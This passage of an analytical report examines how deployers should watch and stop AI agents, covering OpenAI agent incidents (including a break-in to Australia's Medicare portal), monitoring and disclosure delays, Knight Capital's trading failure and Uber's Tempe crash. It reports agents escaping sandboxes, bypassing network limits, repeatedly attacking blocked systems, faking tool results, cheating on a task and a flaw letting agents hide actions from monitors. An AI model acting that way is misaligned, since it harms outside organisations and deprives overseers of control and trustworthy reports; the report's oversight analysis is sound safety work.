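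After "incidents like these", OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

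OpenAI's use of the plural suggests that it didn't pause at the first incident, and it gives no date for the pause. But it handled this deviation better than the one in May. Staff treated the model's behaviour as the problem and kept the model offline until they had changed it. With ExploitGym, staff repaired the service and restarted the agents two days later.

The pause had probably begun before the on-call staff considered the alert of 27 June, since the model was back in use several weeks before 20 July. Some people at OpenAI therefore seem to have already learned that a persistent model may keep looking for a way out of its sandbox when the on-call staff treated that behaviour as no reason to stop.

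The monitor added after the pause can halt a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue. This is a weakness because the user, though well placed to recognise a false alarm, also wants the task finished. For serious alerts, OpenAI would do better to give the decision to someone with no stake in the result, as its later paging rules partly do.

### The incident of 20 September

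The August rules were tested in practice on 20 September, when an agent in a training run was searching for information about the writer of a blog post. OpenAI meant to give it only a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent sent 18 more questions after a test question succeeded.

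Monitoring worked well this time. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the alert came at 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

That is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows for a severe alert. In its safety case, the company assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so this looks like the kind of boundary violation the rule was written for. If it was, someone should have paused the run two hours earlier, regardless of what the automatic system did. Staff may have thought no stop was needed because the system had not triggered one. A deployer that adds an automatic stop should tell its overseers that they must still act when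 the automatic stop fails.

OpenAI responded more strongly once the run was over. It paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. It also decided not to resume training that model. OpenAI took these steps because a safeguard had failed, even though the agent had only asked a chatbot some questions and done little harm.

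Business Standard also quotes OpenAI as saying its training signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", so the agent broke a restriction that its training was supposed to teach it to respect. A clearer written rule might have helped, but OpenAI could hardly have relied on one.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI repaired the network and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found several, including routes to the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses. This restart was more careful than the one on 7 July, when agents regained internet access almost at once.

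### What the outside investigators could check

Almost everything known about who at OpenAI saw what, and when, comes from OpenAI. The company invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently, but asked them mainly to study the agents. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to over 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

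OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the events in May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt adds that the safeguards' effectiveness, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope. The investigators could not confirm why on-call staff gave the advice they did on 27 June, and did not test the claim about paging staff more than a day early.

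The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, but the fakes the investigators saw were small and easy to notice. Some messages between agents were also missing from the data.

METR took no payment for the work but accepted computing credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about the text. They stand by their findings, which are good evidence of how the agents behaved but little help in judging the people who supervised them.

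OpenAI is still reviewing the process and working practices behind its response. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. The committee is part of the OpenAI foundation's board, so it can question management but can't replace an outside investigator. OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to European regulators either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has put a model on the market, and the main model in this attack was never put on the market.

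METR and Redwood later examined some of OpenAI's internal safeguards in a separate pilot review. They announced on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

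## Incidents found late: the Medicare portal and tests run by contractors

OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they did not notice when another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The company learned of this in August, too late to stop the agent, and told the Australian government in September.

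A deployer in that position can still search its records for similar incidents and tell the people affected, though it is less clear that it must. A related problem arises when an AI company lets another firm run its agent, because each may expect the other to be watching.

### A question about medical spending

The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and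 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public reporting page, without using an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. According to the Ukrainian news site BZH Life, Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate statistics about the use of medical services.

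Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). His statement doesn't establish whether the agent broke its instructions. If OpenAI had told the agent to respect access controls, the break-in was a deviation. If the instructions only said what to research, it was a specification fault, because nobody had ruled out running commands on a government server.

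A human researcher would hardly have needed that rule. BZH Life reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept looking for another way in. Most people would stop at the first refusal or ask their employer what to do next.

### Eighty-three days

The dates in this table are in Australian time and come mainly from the tabled documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
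|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

As far as the public evidence shows, nobody at OpenAI knew about the incident for the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then the incident was known and had an identifiable victim.

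Kwon gave his explanation in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that a committee member asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, "but it's not good enough". This explains OpenAI's choice of recipient better than the month it took to write. He also said the company had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures and should probably have consulted more people about it.

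Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI gave a fuller reason. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of something its makers did not intend, largely as a research question, and reported it in research publications and the documents that accompany its models. The Hugging Face break-in had clearly harmed another company's security, so OpenAI followed its ordinary procedure for security incidents and disclosed its role the next day.

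Hugging Face, however, already knew that someone had broken in. Services Australia had not noticed its breach and so depended more on a warning from OpenAI, yet OpenAI was slower to notify it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

The delay also left the portal open to anyone else who found the same weakness. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about ten hours. These are a politician's figures and probably rough, but 29 days is too long even if attackers actually take a week.

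Australia lost some time as well. OpenAI's email went to an address where the public reports security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. A weekend followed, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email. A better-run inbox would have helped, but OpenAI knew that its own agent had broken in and could have telephoned. Head Topics reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Marles about a week before the government received formal notice, but doesn't say whether Altman knew of the breach at the time.

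Sending a message to an unattended inbox is a weak way to meet a duty to inform someone. If the clothing shop discovers that its agent has emailed one customer's address to another, it should make sure the customer whose address was shared sees the warning.

### Searching the records

OpenAI found the Medicare incident through a retrospective review that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. The review covers what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

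A deployer that knows of one deviation has good reason to suspect others, because deviations tend to have causes that affect many runs, such as a gap in the network restrictions or a behavior learned in training. Choosing not to look is therefore a decision about those other deviations too. If a deployer's duty begins with knowledge, OpenAI owed Australia nothing over this particular break-in until August, but its staff had known since late May that some agents were reaching the internet without permission. A search at that point could have been much smaller, though it might not have protected the Medicare portal, because the agent there was doing internet research and may have had permission to be online.

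The search can be quick. When the shop's manager finds the £350 refund for the coat, she can get a list from the payment service of every refund above £200 since the agent started and compare it with her approvals, which might take ten minutes. When she learns about the missing December promise, she can look up every refusal since early December and write to the customers who were entitled to their money.

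OpenAI's search for incidents covers around 50 petabytes of records, uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's specialised chips, and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Three months at that rate would cost at least $45 million. AI systems pick out possible incidents, and human investigators then examine the evidence.

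A small company could not pay for anything similar, and requiring every deployer to reread everything would be unreasonable. A deployer could begin with the runs that share the known fault, such as those that used the same model and had the same internet access. It could then check a random sample of the rest and widen the search if it finds more problems. Even this is possible only if the deployer has kept its logs. Deleting them after a week saves on storage but leaves the company unable to find out whom it has harmed.

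AI filters will miss some incidents, and outsiders can catch a few of these. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to more websites. Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, leaving links to help one another with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote a user's access key into a public log.

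The researchers found all this from public traces, without OpenAI's records. But the Medicare break-in happened inside a server that outsiders couldn't inspect. Only Services Australia and OpenAI had any real chance of discovering it, and Services Australia had missed it. This is a strong reason to expect the deployer to search for intrusions, since otherwise the victim may never find out.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar search after the Hugging Face incident. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government website. That is reassuring only to the extent that the search could detect such a breach. A company could easily test this by planting a few fake incidents among the transcripts.

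### What to tell people, and when

By 26 September, according to TechSpot, OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice even when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't always mean that an agent broke in or saw private data. It has found agents getting round access restrictions, using exposed credentials, injecting commands into websites, and turning public pages into message boards. OpenAI expects to notify more organisations but has found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

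OpenAI blames part of this on its own set-up, admitting that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI can fix those restrictions, but it can't repair other people's servers. In one case TechSpot mentions, a model trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task posted a researcher's GitHub token, which works like a password, in a public repository. Anyone who finds the token can use it until somebody cancels it, so the researcher needs to know within hours. A deployer's duty to act on what it knows therefore includes telling victims about problems that only they can fix.

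There are arguments for waiting. A hasty notice may be wrong and send a small organisation's only technician on a pointless search. If a company sends hundreds of doubtful notices, recipients may start to ignore them, as the shop's manager might ignore her 400 alerts a day. Publicity before a repair can also show attackers where to look.

These arguments mostly concern what a notice contains and who sees it. OpenAI could have called Services Australia on 12 August, said privately that one of its agents appeared to have run commands on the Medicare portal, and sent the details when it had them. Kwon later told the committee that OpenAI would now notify an affected party and work through the situation with it, "even if we don't fully understand the situation".

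He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for any unintended use of the internet. As a result, he said, it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours the previous week. This is a single case on the company's own account, but 48 hours is much faster than the 83 days in the Medicare case. The alarm probably accounts for most of the improvement. Prompt notice could have removed at most the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident. The 54 days before that passed because nobody was reading what the agent did.

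### Australia's response

The Australian government began a review on the day it announced the breach. The review's scope, set out in the *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department, included reporting requirements, AI firms' obligations to notify and cooperate, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it kept the review's findings private.

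Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out the main recommendations. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents, to be reported within a fixed time. Recommendation 8 is that officials consider new criminal penalties. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company develops a model that engages in harmful conduct and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that ...". Albanese also announced a safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to put its AI bill to parliament in 2027.

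None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare incident. Head Topics reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of privacy, though he thought a similar one elsewhere might be more serious. He didn't directly answer a reporter who asked whether the Medicare incident would have broken the proposed laws.

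A reporting deadline that started only when a company learned of an incident would not limit how long the incident could go unnoticed. In the Medicare case, it would have covered the last 29 days but not the 54 days before discovery. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies, including rapid notification, security controls at every stage of development and deployment, and independent evaluation of models. None expressly requires a company to search its past activity, although a duty to identify serious risks might be read that way.

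Heavy penalties could make the gap worse. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues for criminal liability because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He may be right about fines, but if executives risk prosecution for whatever a search turns up, their safest course may be not to search, just as the old Delaware rule favoured directors who heard nothing. Recommendation 4 would partly address this by legally protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. That protection would work best alongside a penalty for failing to search when there was good reason to.

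The proposed offence is also aimed at the company that develops the model, not whoever runs it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI both developed and ran the model. A shop that let a purchased agent cause the same damage would apparently not commit the offence, even if it had ignored complaints for a month.

### When another firm runs the agent

AI companies also give their models to outside specialists to test, particularly for how well a model can break into computers. The specialist may then run the agent while the AI company supplies the model.

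In 2026, three of OpenAI's competitors disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations, with some breaches dating back to April. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation's systems. Google made its disclosure in September. BZH Life briefly mentions that Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cyber security test in May, about four months earlier.

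Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that Meta's model gained unintended internet access through a misconfiguration, which a spokesperson compared to the earlier incidents at other companies. The word "misconfigured" doesn't identify who made the mistake, and the article doesn't mention a contractor. Nor does it include who was watching the model, who could have stopped it, or who notified the hacked organisation. A company that discloses such an incident ought to include these details, because they determine who failed in which duty.

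Nairametrics takes Meta's explanation to mean that the testing environment was at fault, not the model. Whether that is right depends on the agent's instructions. In a security test, the agent's job is to break into something. If its instructions treat every machine it can reach as part of the exercise, and someone has left an internet connection open, the agent may attack a real company while doing exactly what it was told. The fault is then in the instructions, and closing the connection largely fixes the problem. If the instructions name the permitted targets, attacking any other machine violates them. Closing the connection then protects outsiders, but the model may still ignore limits in its next job.

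Suppose an AI company hires a testing firm, which builds the network, writes the tasks and runs the agents on its own machines. The model stays on the AI company's servers, and every step of the agent's work passes through them as text. The firm can see the network traffic, so it can more easily notice a connection to a stranger's server. The AI company can see the text and knows more about how this model tends to misbehave. The firm can stop the test by switching off its machines, and the company can stop it by withdrawing access to the model.

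An agent that two parties can watch and stop should be safer than one with a single overseer, but it will be less safe if the firm assumes that the company reads the text and the company assumes that the firm has checked the network. Their contract could say who checks the network before the start, who reads the agent's activity during the test, and that either party may stop it without the other's consent. It should also settle who tells a victim. The sensible rule is that whoever finds out first tells the victim at once, because the victim gains nothing by waiting for the two companies to discuss who was at fault.

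An AI company that can cut off the model at any moment has kept a good deal of control, even if a contractor runs the test. The exception for retained control therefore undermines much of the argument the company might make that it owes nothing more once it has chosen a competent contractor, as a homeowner might say of her electrician. Similarly, Australia's proposed offence would apply to the model's developer no matter who had set up the test.

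Anthropic has used that kind of control. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the tests prevents further accidents of this kind until they resume, but it also means learning less about what the models can do. It is a better response than repairing one network setting and carrying on, as OpenAI did on 7 July. Before restarting, Anthropic and its testers would still need to agree on who watches the agents.

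The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, avoided the problem of divided responsibility in its July 2026 tests by running the agents, examining their actions, and publishing the results itself. It doesn't sell the models, so it had less to lose by publishing than a company would. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. An overseer who ended each run at the first unsanctioned action could have prevented at most nine of them, because the other 10 were the first in their runs. Preventing those 10 would have required limits on what the agents could reach or a check before each action.

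## Knight Capital and the rules for trading algorithms

Limits and checks before each action are ordinary practice on stock markets, where firms' software sends orders far faster than a person could approve them. American and EU law require firms to control these programs while they run, even though the programs follow exactly the rules that programmers wrote in advance. If full instructions could ever free a deployer from watching, it would be here, because a trading program can't misread its rules or lose one halfway through a job.

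The best-known failure of a trading algorithm happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a New Jersey firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge tested them.

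### The server with the old code

Knight carried out customers' orders with a program called SMARS, which received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

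Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

During the July installation, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On seven servers the flag now started the new function, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

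At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The emails concerned a separate set of orders, and the runaway trading hadn't started yet. But the same installation mistake caused both, and staff had almost an hour and a half to trace it. OpenAI's on-call staff at least investigated their alert of 27 June before letting the run continue, whereas nobody at Knight made any decision about the emails.

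### Forty-five minutes of trading

After the market opened, 212 parent orders went through the defective code. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to over four million trades in 154 stocks. The trades averaged about 1,500 a second and covered more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't pass this to SMARS.

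This was a deviation, because each parent order specified a quantity and SMARS kept trading past it. But the code ran as written. Knight was wrong about which instructions were in force. The clothing shop's owner would make the same mistake if he updated his agent's returns policy but missed one of eight copies answering customers.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it held. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

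Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone looking at it had to know them already. When trading was heavy, the screen also lagged and showed inaccurate figures. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible.

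### The repair that made it worse

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. The team tried an often sensible first step, undoing the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That code was all that stopped the flag from starting Power Peg, so further orders set off the same runaway trading on those seven servers.

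The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If staff are instructed to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards, nobody needs to understand the fault before acting. But SMARS carried at least about 1% of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it would have held up many customers' orders, and a technician might hesitate to do that on her own authority. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of more than $10 million a minute. At that rate, five minutes of hesitation would have cost about $50 million.

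Knight had also repaired an earlier fault too narrowly. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but it didn't examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What the American rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, that have an erroneous price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

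Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out, and no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders automatically. The SEC criticised Knight for relying on a monitoring tool that depended entirely on people and could not stop an order. So under this rule, an attentive overseer doesn't make up for a missing automatic limit. Monitoring is still necessary, and *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the release that adopted the rule, requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

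The release also requires the controls to be under the firm's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The National Law Review explains that a firm may use another company's risk-management tools if it keeps exclusive control of them and investigates them itself, rather than relying only on the supplier's assurances. A broker that needed its supplier's help desk to switch off an agent, as the shop's manager did, would probably be breaking the rule.

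Firms must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. This is more demanding than the *Caremark* duty to have a reporting system. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The wording was accidental, and both he and eight senior employees who had signed similar statements believed the controls did comply. The firm's first assessment had largely confirmed that the existing controls worked as intended, but it didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The shop's owner could make the same mistake if he tests every instruction he has written but doesn't consider what he has left out.

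The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls, so a software error alone doesn't violate it. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its systems. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's trading losses, so avoiding such losses was already a much stronger reason for the firm to install limits. The rule matters more for the investors who traded at distorted prices, because their losses didn't appear in Knight's accounts.

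### Live monitoring in the EU

EU law is more explicit about watching. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk-control function must both do this, and the risk staff must not report to the trader. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, adds that the head of a trading desk isn't independent of the desk's traders.

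The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible. At Knight's average speed, SMARS would have made over 7,000 trades in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert. The regulation therefore also requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Another control, a throttle, disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member turns it back on. A sensibly set throttle would probably have stopped SMARS early.

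Firms must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. To use it, they must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. The kill function can't reverse completed trades, so it would not have undone the four million that Knight had already made. Cancelling existing orders also doesn't necessarily prevent an algorithm from sending new ones. Firms therefore also need arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market, a plan for the positions left behind, and a policy on when to use the kill function. They must review and test these arrangements every year.

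The rules require risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the traders. Compliance staff without access to the kill function must at all times be able to reach someone who has it. The firm must also test its emergency contacts outside trading hours. A firm remains fully responsible when it buys its software from someone else. In ESMA's view, outsourcing contracts should let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

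The European Commission's regulation has applied since 3 January 2018, and its main requirements appear unchanged. ESMA's (2026) non-binding briefing of 26 February still relies on the original articles on limits, monitoring and the kill function. Law firm Arendt's *EU Commission proposes radical overhaul of trading and post-trading infrastructures* describes a proposed overhaul of EU market law that would move key rules for trading venues into a directly applicable regulation. That part of the proposal concerns exchanges and similar venues, not trading firms' own controls.

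These rules haven't made every firm careful. After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national regulators found that most firms they examined had controls, but that these were "not always robust". The briefing now tells firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, a check that would have caught Power Peg.

Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority published a review of trading firms' controls in August 2025. Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes that the review introduced no new rules. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, some firms still had no formal written procedures for deploying algorithms, and it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for the controls. Knight also had no written deployment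 procedure for SMARS 13 years earlier.

### What carries over to AI agents

Trading is much easier to monitor than most of the work people give to AI agents. An order has a price and a quantity, which software can compare with a limit almost instantly, and a firm can add up the value of its positions. A trading algorithm affects the outside world essentially only by placing, changing or cancelling orders, and an exchange will accept a command to cancel them. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh had no price or quantity for software to check against a limit.

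The refund agent falls in between. The shop can cap each payment and the total per hour, and it can compare refunds with what the customer originally paid, just as a trading firm compares child orders with their parent. It needs both, because an agent that can't send £350 for the coat might send two payments of £175. ESMA warns firms about traders who split orders in the same way to get round a block. These checks wouldn't help with the jumper refund that was wrongly refused.

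A deployer can still count some of what an agent does during open-ended research, such as the commands it runs or the times a website refuses it access, but these counts are only rough signs of trouble. A legitimate search may be refused dozens of times, while the agent in the Medicare portal did harm through a public page. A person or another AI system therefore has to read what the agent is doing, which is slower and less certain than checking a number against a limit.

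An AI agent is also harder to stop than a trading algorithm. A trading firm knows which exchanges hold its orders, but an agent may have sent emails, changed files and started other agents on several companies' systems, which may each have a different way to undo those actions or no way at all. Trading firms must be able to trace every order to its source, and deployers can adapt that rule by recording which agent took each action and who is responsible for that agent. Such a record would have helped OpenAI when it was shutting down its research models in July.

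The rules about people and procedures are easier to apply to other agents because they don't depend on what the software does. A second person can check that an update has reached every copy of an agent, and a named person can decide whether to restart it after an automatic stop. Neither the American nor the EU rule binds an ordinary shop, and two independent watchers would cost it more than they saved. The EU regulation scales many of its requirements to the nature, size and complexity of a firm's business. A single page might be enough for the shop. It would list the manager's mobile number, the payment service's emergency line, and the number of wrong refunds at which the manager must suspend the agent before looking for the cause.

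## Driverless cars: Uber in Tempe, Waymo and school buses, and the British statute

The manager of the clothing shop can suspend her refund agent first and look for the cause afterwards, but someone watching a driverless car may have only two or three seconds to notice a danger and brake. When Uber tested such cars, it paid people to sit in the driver's seat and watch. Waymo's taxis have nobody in that seat, so the company has to watch the cars itself. Britain has passed a law that lets the person in the seat stop watching if a company takes responsibility for the driving.

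### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not on a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

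| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
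| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. That was an avoidable specification fault, since Uber trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers.

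Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to check the hazard and let the operator take over. The software did not alert her when that second began. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

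Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, and relied on Vasquez's attention instead. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, the car either avoided a dummy or slowed down a great deal.

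### What telling her to watch achieved

Uber told its operators to watch the road and the software, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and stay off their phones. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. On the night of the crash, her account streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash. Vasquez would probably have saved Herzberg if she had been watching the road, but Uber's instruction to watch it was not enough to make her do so.

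The instruction was still worth giving. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, whom the software handled poorly. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars hit something only twice during automated tests. One hit a bent bollard, and the other hit a parked car after its operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Attentive operators probably prevented other collisions, though the records can't show how many.

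Vasquez's phone use violated Uber's instructions, and Uber had a camera pointing at her that could have revealed it. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained nine. Uber therefore knew that some of its operators weren't watching. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

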